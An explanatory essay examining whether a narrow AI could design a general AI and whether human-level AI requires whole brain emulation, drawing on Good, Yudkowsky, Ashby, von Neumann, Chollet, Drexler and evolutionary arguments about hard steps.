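# Whether a narrow AI can design a general one, and whether general AI can be reached without whole brain emulation

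## The two claims and what they mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including tasks it was not built for. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about how to build such a system without a full theory of how minds work. Two claims recur. One is that a system that is below human level overall, and competent only in a limited field, could design a general AI if its builders optimised it for that job. The other is that engineers can reach human-level AI only by scanning a human brain and running the result on a computer, which is called whole brain emulation.

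The two claims are hard to reconcile. If a narrow system designed a general AI out of ordinary software, the claim that general AI requires whole brain emulation would be false. Both claims could be true only in the unusual case where the narrow system works out how to emulate a brain. They could also both be false, since people might design general AI themselves without emulating a brain.

### Narrow, general and sub-human

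A narrow AI is competent in only one field or a few, however strong it is there. A car's route planner, for example, finds a quick way across an unfamiliar city better than most drivers would, but it can do nothing else.

A general AI would handle the wide range of tasks that people expect of one another, and handle them as well as people do. For example, a small firm can hire a bookkeeper and later ask her to calm an angry customer or find out why deliveries are late, though nobody trained her for either.

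A system is "sub-human" if its overall ability across all cognitive tasks is below that of a competent human professional, even if it beats the professional at some of them. A kitchen voice assistant of the 2010s did long division faster than its owner but could not have done a receptionist's job. Narrow systems are sub-human almost by definition, because they fail at most tasks. But a sub-human system need not be narrow, since it might do a little of everything and do most of it badly.

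An AI system can be sub-human overall and still better than people at designing AI. Suppose examiners set a hundred kinds of task, and designing AI draws on eight of them, such as writing code and planning experiments. A system that beats the professionals on those eight and fails most of the other ninety-two fits both descriptions. The number eight is doubtful, though. If designing AI draws on seventy of the hundred, a system that beats people at it is already most of the way to being general, and is unlikely to be sub-human overall.

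An optimising compiler shows the pattern on a small scale. It turns a programmer's code into fast machine instructions but has no general ability. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) observes that programmers now leave most code optimisation to compilers. A person might still do better on a short, critical stretch of code, but the compiler does better overall because it is fast and does not get bored.

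### The argument for a narrow designer

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Designing AI, including general AI, is a bounded task.
2. People can optimise a system for any bounded task without making the system general.
3. Therefore people can make a narrow system that designs a general AI.

The conclusion follows if "bounded" means the same thing in both premises, but it may not. Chess is bounded in two respects. Its subject matter is small, and each game ends with a clear result. The clear result makes optimisation easy, because a programmer can set up a search loop that repeatedly proposes designs, tests them and keeps the better ones, with the game result as the evaluator, the test that decides which designs to keep. Designing AI may well be bounded in subject matter, since it is one profession among many and people learn it in a few years. It is much less clear whether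 AI design has a comparable test of success.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that when an algorithm has one job, a tester can compare the old and new versions to see which is faster or makes fewer errors. With general-purpose software, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so it is hard to establish that the new version is an improvement at all. Someone who wants a narrow system to design a general one must therefore supply a way to evaluate generality, and the first premise implicitly assumes that a usable one exists. Yudkowsky expected the same limit to apply early on, when a weak AI taking part in its own construction would have to work on small components, with clear performance measures that its programmers had given it.

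The argument also leaves open how much of the designing the system must do. Yampolskiy separates direct self-improvement, in which the system makes all the changes, from indirect forms, such as a team of human scientists and AI programs. Yudkowsky described a scale of how much the AI contributes. At the bottom, a programmer with the AI achieves hardly more than one with an ordinary compiler. Further up, the AI does a significant part of the work, but nearly all real progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. At the highest stage he listed, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are still better at it. A system low on this scale is a tool that designers use, so the claim that a narrow AI can design a general one is interesting only near the top.

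### Where the idea came from

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is nearly as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a 1951 text by the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

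Good's early version, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), was a construction plan. He reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because the baby's brain took billions of years to evolve and only about a million of those went into its human form. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it possible but unlikely that machines would hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for retrieving information.

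The better-known version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

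Both versions are often cited in support of machines designing AI, but neither supports the claim that a narrow AI could design a general one. In each, the machine is broadly intelligent before it designs anything, and it is good at design because of that breadth. The claim about narrow designers puts skill at design before broad intelligence, so it needs a separate defence.

In the mailing-list message *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky took credit for the term "seed AI" and described it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His 2002 paper defines it more fully as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement. Most self-improving software lacks this property. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler that optimises its own code. The first pass might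 make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, but the gains stop after a few more passes because the compiler has become faster without becoming better at finding improvements.

Yudkowsky denied that seed AI is a way around the problem of general intelligence, and he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". An AI that starts with little intelligence has little to improve itself with. But he thought an AI could become better than people at programming before it matched them overall. He compared a human programmer, who has no sense organ for code, to a painter who has no visual cortex and must reason out each dot of paint. Designers could give an AI such a sense, which he called a codic modality, to let it perceive structure in programs much as people see objects in a scene. Advantages like this might let an "infrahuman" AI, his word for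 a mind like a human one but substantially weaker, excel in a few fields.

In one passage, he went further and wrote that the loop might take off even without general cognition, since evolution produced general intelligence without having any itself. He still recommended aiming for general cognition first, partly because he saw no way to give a non-deliberating process anything like human moral concerns.

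Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, placed the threshold for such a feedback loop at a machine that is better than humans at AI design. Because this condition covers only one skill, a machine could meet it and still be sub-human overall.

A narrow designer need not improve itself. It could stay fixed while its designs get better, as natural selection stayed much the same while brains grew more capable. A common objection, which Yampolskiy reports as a "Catch 22", is that recursive self-improvement needs more-than-human ability to get started. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to a designer that stays fixed.

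### The argument for emulation as the only way

The second claim also rests on two premises:

1. Nobody understands general intelligence well enough to write it down as a program.
2. Copying a brain needs no such understanding.
3. Therefore copying a brain is the only way to human-level AI.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the standard account, defines whole brain emulation as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In its terms, a simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some suitable level of detail. Programs that let a modern computer run games written for an old console are emulators in this sense, because they recreate what the console's processor and memory did.

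The distinction has a formal version. Suppose a system's state x changes with inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow and no model could meet this standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

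The first premise has a respectable history. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine required knowing more about "the human brain or human thought or both". But he drew a different conclusion from it. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and did not suggest that anyone would copy a particular brain.

In support of the second premise, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment. Engineers could in principle build one without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised the way it is. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The 2008 roadmap adds that researchers would still need some functional understanding to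 recognise which data matter and to test whether a model is working, a qualification that popular versions of the argument tend to drop. So the second premise is right that emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but emulation does require some understanding of how the brain works.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. They show that copying the brain is a way to proceed without the missing theory. To show that it is the *only* way, the argument needs a further premise, that every other method requires that theory. Weaker positions, such as the economist Robin Hanson's case that emulation may well arrive first, do not depend on this premise.

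### Copying, searching and training

There are at least three ways to get a working mind without a theory of minds, including copying and search. Copying reproduces the parts of a mind that already works. Search generates many designs and keeps those that score well, so knowledge of what works builds up in the surviving designs and nobody needs it beforehand. Evolution is the precedent for search, and Yudkowsky described it as the limiting case of design-and-test, in which the designer has no intelligence.

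Training starts with a system that can learn and gives it experience. In a 1950 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that people could program it easily. Good's lizard-to-baby plan is also a form of training. In current practice the learner is usually an artificial neural network, and training adjusts its numerical settings in many small steps to reduce its errors on examples. Engineers write the learning procedure, but the network acquires its skills through training.

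These methods can be combined freely. For example, a search loop can look for better learning procedures, but each candidate must be trained before it can be scored. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) instead sorts the pathways by their closeness to the brain: AI built from the ground up, AI based loosely on the brain's principles, and whole brain emulation. For the two claims, it is more useful to sort them by what substitutes for the missing theory. A narrow designer would mostly be searching, possibly with great skill. The claim that only emulation will work amounts to a prediction that search and training will both fail to produce general AI.

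### What would count as evidence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, discussed a related dispute over how fast self-improving AI would advance. He proposed that each side state its position formally, so that it could say which underlying models of growth it thinks past observations have refuted. For the two claims here, it also helps to ask which future observations would count for or against them. Each claim calls for a different kind of observation, because one is about what can happen and the other is about what cannot.

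One clear success would establish that a narrow system can design a general one. The designer would have to be narrow and make the important design decisions itself, and the system it designed would have to do well on tasks the evaluator didn't score. Designs that handled a growing range of tasks while the designer stayed as limited as before would be partial evidence. The claim would lose support if gains regularly failed to extend beyond what the evaluator measured, or if systems became good at AI design only as they became good at most other things.

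That last possibility makes recent results harder to interpret. A language model that writes code for AI experiments can usually also translate a letter and explain a tax form. If such a model designs a better AI and falls short of professionals across the full range of tasks, the result shows that a system can design a better AI while still sub-human overall, but it shows much less about whether a narrow system can.

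A single general AI that was not copied from a brain would disprove the claim that general AI can be reached only through whole brain emulation. Until one exists, the evidence is a matter of degree and depends on whether AI built without emulation keeps getting broader or stalls. A stall would support the claim only if it were caused by the missing theory of intelligence, since a shortage of computing power or data would also cause one. A working emulation would prove that copying a brain is possible, but not that it is the only way to reach general AI.

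The claim could also fail if whole brain emulation turned out to be infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom list assumptions on which emulation depends, including scale separation, which means that at some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can ignore everything smaller and still get the behaviour right. They write that emulation would be infeasible if experiments showed that no such level exists. Anyone who still held that copying the brain was the only way to reach human-level AI would then have to conclude that it is impossible.

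## Whether a designer can build something more capable than itself

If nothing could design anything more capable than itself, no narrow AI could design a general one, however good the technology became. Critics have given several reasons to believe in this limit. The most direct is that a machine can only produce what its designer put into it.

### Getting out more than the designer put in

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), took up this objection in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952). As Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* explains, a programmer who lists all the good moves in advance gets a machine that plays no better than the programmer. Ashby proposed giving the machine a source of random variation and letting it select by results. It would then keep whatever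 won games, including play that its designer would never have thought of. The editor who introduced the paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected essays, concluded that such a machine has two designers, the person who built it and the environment, which supplies information that the person lacked.

Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) argues that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possible answers, and that producing the set is easy. His example is an equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from a stock of 50. There are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 yes-or-no signals are enough to specify any one of them. If each collision in a cubic centimetre of air is read as a signal, according to whether the molecule turns left or right, the equation appears more than 100,000 times a second. A doodling child might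 also write it, but would just as readily write false ones. After some training in mathematics, the child stops producing the false ones and becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive".

Ashby then argued that a small act of selection can bring about a larger one. Choosing one item from N counts as log₂ N bits of selection. He imagined hesitating between the only two plumbers he knew and settling on Green, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. He compared this to a stoker who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal. The factory's power comes from energy already in the coal, which the stoker's work only releases.

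The comparison also shows that the objection is partly right, because selecting more than the designer can requires information from somewhere, though not necessarily from the designer. The secretary can select 15.6 bits only because somebody printed a directory, and a chess machine can outplay its designer only because finished games show which play works.

Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four electrical boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the center, the machine drew new internal settings from a table of random numbers, and it stopped when all four were stable. The table allowed about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out which would succeed. Steadying four needles is an easy problem, so the Homeostat shows that the principle works but not how far it extends.

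A second version of the objection is that machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann, lecturing at the University of Illinois in 1949, pointed out that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Yet living things have descended from ancestors far simpler than themselves. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build equally or more complex ones. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of simple parts.

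Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, describes the scheme behind this conclusion. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a stored description specifies, a copier, which duplicates the description, and a controller, which runs the other two. To reproduce, the machine copies its description, builds a new machine from one copy and gives the new machine another. If a random error alters a section of the description that these three parts don't depend on, the new machine and its descendants will have a new feature, and nothing in the scheme stops such features from accumulating.

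Von Neumann showed that a builder needn't be more complicated than what it builds. But his result concerns complexity, and a more complex machine need not be more intelligent. It also doesn't explain where better descriptions come from. Most random errors in a description are useless or harmful, so something must select the few good ones, as survival does in natural evolution.

### Understanding the design

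Random variation is a poor model of engineering, because people who design engines understand them. It is natural to expect that a designer of minds must likewise understand minds, perhaps starting with its own. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) says that a general AI must become smart enough to understand its own design, and calls this the "one absolute prerequisite" of an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel, who both worked on building general AI, thought the condition would be met. They argued that if at least some people can understand the design of a general AI, then a system with the full range of human abilities can too. A machine just clever enough to be a general household servant would not qualify. In their account, the explosion starts when a better-qualified system begins work at an AI laboratory.

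Alexander Kruel, a blogger who criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion, was less sure that the condition could be met. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, he asked how anyone knows that a given level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, when many people cannot handle the complexity of a worm's brain.

Even if Kruel is right, his doubt, like the "Catch 22" objection, does not apply to a designer that leaves itself unchanged. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote only about what follows once a general AI exists, and treated building the first one as a separate question. Their prerequisite is also less strict than it sounds. To the worry that the system's software might be too complex for it to improve, they answer that it could run the same software on faster hardware. That would require it to understand chips, but not its own thinking.

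Understanding the thing it is designing can save a narrow designer an enormous amount of work. Ashby gave the example of a problem with 1,000 components, each with 100 possible settings. Testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ tests. At one test a second, that is more than 10¹⁹⁹² years, and a machine that ran a million tests every microsecond would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if the tester can judge each component separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. Knowing which parts of a problem are independent can therefore save more time than testing faster.

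Ashby listed other properties of problems that shorten a search without requiring the searcher to understand anything. The most important is continuity, meaning that small changes to a design have small effects on how well it works. A searcher can then improve a design step by step, because a half-right design scores better than a wrong one. Aircraft designers benefit from continuity in much of their work but lose it near the speed of sound, where the behaviour of the air changes abruptly. Training neural networks also relies on continuity. A designer can therefore get by with little understanding if its problem is continuous or can be split into parts and solved separately, but will need a great deal otherwise.

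### Whether faster thinking produces new ideas

Kruel raised a different objection in 2012. He thought that supporters of the intelligence explosion were assuming that conceptual revolutions require only computing power. He asked whether a chimpanzee's brain, sped up a million times, would quickly reach human intelligence, and whether a Babylonian mathematician uploaded to a supercomputer would discover modern physics. He argued that nobody had known to look for the great discoveries, so more thinking time would not have led to them. In his earlier essay, he had written that intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck" to produce genuine novelty.

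The usual answer is to imagine speeding up a more promising mind. Yudkowsky did so in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He supposed that AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. Progress might then be only 50 times faster instead of 1,000, he wrote, but that is still much faster. Loosemore and Goertzel add that companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow.

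These replies work for researchers, who can already do the job, but not for the chimpanzee, which Kruel chose because it lacks something that speed does not supply. The same is true of a narrow AI such as a route planner, which would still only plan routes if it ran on a chip a thousand times faster.

Kruel's point about luck, however, partly undermines his argument. If new ideas depend on luck, a system that makes a million attempts while a person makes one will get lucky more often, provided that it can recognise a lucky result. In the earlier essay, he asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter under the essay replied that one now had. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero did the same for the board game Go. It began without any record of human games, played against itself for three days and ended far above the best human players. It produced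 strategies that people had missed throughout the game's history.

AlphaGo Zero had an advantage that the Babylonian would not have had. It could test every idea immediately, because the rules of Go determine who has won and take almost no computation to apply. A theory of physics has to be tested by experiments, many of which cannot be sped up. AI design falls somewhere between the two. Its experiments run on computers, so faster hardware speeds them up, but a single test may require training a large and expensive system. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he supposed that his sped-up researchers would choose smaller experiments.

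### Specialised minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network library Keras, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and that neither is general. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that superhuman AI will be created by civilisation as a whole rather than by any individual. Such an AI would therefore be no more able than a single person to design something more capable than itself. According to The New Atlantis, the writer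 Kevin Kelly also holds that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either.

Yudkowsky's reply to the theorem is that "all possible problems" includes a vast majority with no pattern in them, where the past is no guide to the future. The real world is full of patterns, and methods can differ in how many kinds of pattern they pick up. He compared ways of predicting a series of coin flips:

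- A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half, reaches about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, and adapts to a coin with any bias.
- A person can also notice that the coin is repeating heads, tails, tails, and then predict almost every flip. Laplace's rule would settle at one third and never see the cycle.

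Each predictor in the list is more general than the one before it, though none is the best on every possible sequence. This relative generality is enough for the concept of general AI to make sense, because a general AI does not have to solve every possible problem.

The MIRI post argues that the argument from civilisation needs the premise that when humanity puts a lot of effort into a problem, no single system can get much further alone. Games refute this premise. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go, and the computer Deep Blue had already beaten the world's best chess player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov also won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests to Yudkowsky that human minds combine inefficiently. He challenged Chollet's side to say what makes building an AI different from winning at chess. One plausible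 answer, again, is that general intelligence has no test as clear as checkmate.

Chollet's position is a stronger objection to general AI than to the idea that a narrow system could design it. If human intelligence is specialised, then specialised minds have designed every AI so far, so being specialised doesn't prevent a system from designing AI. His point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. A narrow designer would use existing computers, data and published methods, and engineers might run its experiments. The larger these contributions are, the less it means to say that the narrow system designed the result.

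### Whether AI research divides into narrow jobs

How broad a system must be to design AI depends on what the work involves. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development consists of many bounded tasks, which can be done by separate services that each deliver a particular kind of result with limited time and resources. One might propose network designs while another writes code or tests the trained system. No service needs to understand the whole process or rewrite itself. The services improve one another, because better tools for developing AI help to develop better tools. Drexler expected that such a collection could eventually produce a system for any task people wanted done, and he called this comprehensive AI services.

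If he is right, the services can be broad as a collection while each one stays narrow. The services that do AI research would together cover one profession, which fits the definition of a narrow system reasonably well. Loosemore and Goertzel, who argued for a different picture, also thought the research splits up easily. They expected so many separable problems that AI systems working on them would hardly ever have to wait for one another.

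Ashby's figures show how much such a division would save, but he assumed that each component could be judged independently. The parts of an AI system often affect one another. A training setting that suits a small network can ruin a large one, so a set of services could improve every part and still produce a worse whole. Somebody has to decide where to divide the work and whether the assembled product works well. Kruel similarly wrote that programs which excel at separate tasks will not necessarily combine into a coherent agent. The services Drexler proposes must still fit together, even though he does not need them to form a coherent agent.

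People who doubt that AI research is a narrow skill can point to two parts of it, setting the problem and judging the result. Ashby imagined a machine that would search for a way of organising society in which unemployment stays below 100,000, violent crimes stay below ten a week and every family has at least £500 a year. A person has to choose these conditions, and that takes a sense of everything else people care about, because a police state could satisfy all three. A specification for general AI would be harder to write, because it has to cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Deciding what belongs in it and judging whether a system answers unfamiliar questions well seem to require the breadth that a narrow designer lacks.

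People could do this part themselves. The narrow system would then be a powerful tool in a human project, which puts it lower on Yudkowsky's scale of how much the AI contributes. Or people could write the tests once and let the system search for designs that pass them. The system would then get more of the credit, but the tests would still have to work on designs that the people who wrote them never imagined.

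People have tended to overestimate how much general intelligence a task needs, so new guesses call for caution. The article that became Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) used chess to illustrate the question of whether a machine could think, and noted that the machine might well beat the person who designed its program. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) records that computer scientists have compared chess to the fruit fly since the mid-1960s, as a simple subject from which to learn about complicated ones. Programs later beat champions at backgammon, chess and Go, but they were good for little else. So a machine may not need broad intelligence, or anything like human thought, to do a task that takes a person broad intelligence and years of study.

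Ashby warned in 1956 that chess was a misleading test of a mechanical brain. Moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position, whereas in the problems he expected such a brain to face, small changes commonly have small effects. By that standard, chess is unusually hard to search, though easy to score. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener observed that game-playing machines, much like human experts, choose moves using incomplete strategic evaluations. The results of finished games can expose mistakes in these evaluations and help correct them.

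So the record of games supports Drexler best on the parts of AI research that have a clear score, such as making a program run faster. It is weaker evidence about judging generality, which has no final score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one kind of task does not justify assuming broad ability beyond it. A system that writes excellent training code might be a poor judge of the resulting model.

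### What a good evaluator can make of bad ideas

Even a very weak proposer can find improvements if a search loop allows it enough attempts, so much depends on how well the loop judges the results. If each proposed change has a probability of 0.0001 of being a real improvement, 100,000 tries will produce ten real improvements on average. The chance of getting none is (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005.

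The loop still has to distinguish real improvements from bad changes. Suppose 10 of 100,000 proposed changes are real improvements, and the evaluator passes all 10. If it also passes 1 bad change in 1,000, it will accept about 100 bad changes, and only about 9% of the changes it accepts will be real improvements. If it passes 1 bad change in 100,000, it will accept about one bad change, and about 91% will be real improvements. If a typical bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the first loop makes the system worse and the second makes it better, even though both use the same proposer.

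Other changes to the loop give these results:

| Loop | Real improvements accepted | Bad changes accepted | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposer, evaluator passes 1 bad change in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The same, with ten times as many tries | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same, with a proposer ten times as good | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The same, with a proposer a hundred times as good | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
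| Original proposer, evaluator passes 1 bad change in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The share of accepted proposals that are good is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the chance that a proposal is good, s is the chance that the evaluator accepts a good one and f is the chance that it accepts a bad one. This share does not depend on the number of tries, because more tries yield more accepted proposals, good and bad, in the same proportion.

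As the table shows, a proposer a hundred times as good raises the share as much as an evaluator a hundred times as strict. But if the evaluator is reliable, builders can make up for a weak proposer by running more tries, which computers make easy. More tries don't make up for an evaluator that passes bad changes as readily as good ones, because the share of real improvements stays at p however long the loop runs. A cleverer proposer is also partly an evaluator, because it improves its proposals by discarding bad ideas before offering them, as Ashby's child does after some lessons in mathematics.

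Builders can make an evaluator stricter by adding a second test. If two independent tests each pass 1 bad change in 1,000, together they will pass 1 in a million. But two tests of the same kind are not independent, because an ability left out of one will be left out of the other, and a search that runs long enough will find designs that exploit the gap. For a narrow system trying to design a general one, the gap is every task that the tests do not cover. A more intelligent proposer would not close it, so what such a designer can build is limited mainly by how well its evaluator can recognise general ability.

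## Evolution as an unintelligent designer, and what repeating it would cost

Natural selection is a search loop that contains no knowledge of how brains work, yet it produced general intelligence in people. This is the best evidence that a designer can build something more intelligent than itself.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this observation into an argument, which he offered alongside a separate one from brain emulation:

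1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably arrive before long, unless something such as a disaster or a ban prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He defended the second premise by arguing that people can use intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should produce intelligence much faster. He also noted that someone could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed outside help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

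The argument proves that variation and selection can turn very simple organisms into generally intelligent ones, so no law of nature requires a designer to be as intelligent as its product. It does not prove that repeating the process on a computer would be practical. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly long before people built aircraft. But nobody could have worked out from these animals how much an aircraft would cost to build.

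Evolution is also an awkward model for a narrow AI. Its test was survival and reproduction, which depend on everything that matters to an organism's life at once. Bacteria pass that test without a brain, and human-level intelligence appeared late, in one lineage. In a footnote, Chalmers allowed that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones. But he said he meant a more direct kind of creation, and that people are the clearest example of a system capable of it.

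### How much luck it took

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. The first holds that evolution's success shows the problem is not terribly hard, so engineers will solve it by some method. The second holds that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers. Both versions assume that intelligence could evolve without extraordinary luck, which is harder to establish than it looks.

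Perhaps brains improve smoothly and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours, or perhaps only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, everyone who asks how likely this is lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. We therefore seem unable to infer how likely it was from the fact that it happened on Earth. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. If only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence, a computer rerun of evolution would have to simulate an unmanageable number of planets before one succeeded.

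How strong the objection is depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and the two main rules for doing so give different answers. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten.

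- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some class, such as all humans. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Afterwards heads has a probability of 100/101, since everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads but only 1% are after tails.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Afterwards the two are equal.

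Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the objection holds because easy and hard evolution both predict that every member of the class will find intelligence on its planet. The objection fails under the Self-Indication Assumption, because easy evolution produces about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us than hard evolution does, and so becomes that many times more likely.

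The second result is almost too strong. Someone who used this rule would bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite by a trillion trillion to one. The rule also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided this had any chance of being true to begin with. Anyone who thinks biological evidence should affect the answer therefore has reason to see what follows without the rule.

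### Abilities that evolved more than once

The selection effect applies only to what our own ancestors needed to evolve. People would exist even if octopuses were stupid, so the intelligence of octopuses is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

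Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is probably not very hard, but they add several cautions. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution cannot extend to human-level intelligence, much as nobody could turn a chess program into a general AI by improving its chess. The shared ancestor may also have had some lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. For example, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Finally, no animal outside the human line has reached human-level intelligence, although this is weak evidence of difficulty because the first species to get there may crowd out the rest.

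In slides on the same subject, Shulman described three remaining possibilities. Either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or the step from crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor's brain happened to be unusually easy to extend. Each of the last two would make repeating evolution harder, but at a different stage. A designer that starts from an existing AI could avoid the risk of an ancestor whose brain is hard to extend, but still get stuck on the final step to human-level intelligence.

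### Hard steps

Another line of evidence is that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, as the physicist Brandon Carter noted in 1983. Evolution and the burning of the Sun seem largely unrelated, so the typical time needed to evolve intelligence could be far shorter or far longer than the Sun's life. If it were far shorter, people should find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it were far longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. Carter chose the second explanation and inferred that human evolution had passed through at most one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he revised the count and considered whether the origin of life was itself a hard step.

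Simple mathematics gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. So among planets that complete them all within a habitable period T, a fraction (t/T)ⁿ have finished by time t, and the last step comes on average at nT/(n + 1). With Carter's T of ten billion years and people arriving after 4.5 billion, the best fit is one step. Later estimates put the habitable period at five or six billion years, and if people arrived 80% of the way through it, the best fit is four steps. Large numbers fit badly, since with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did.

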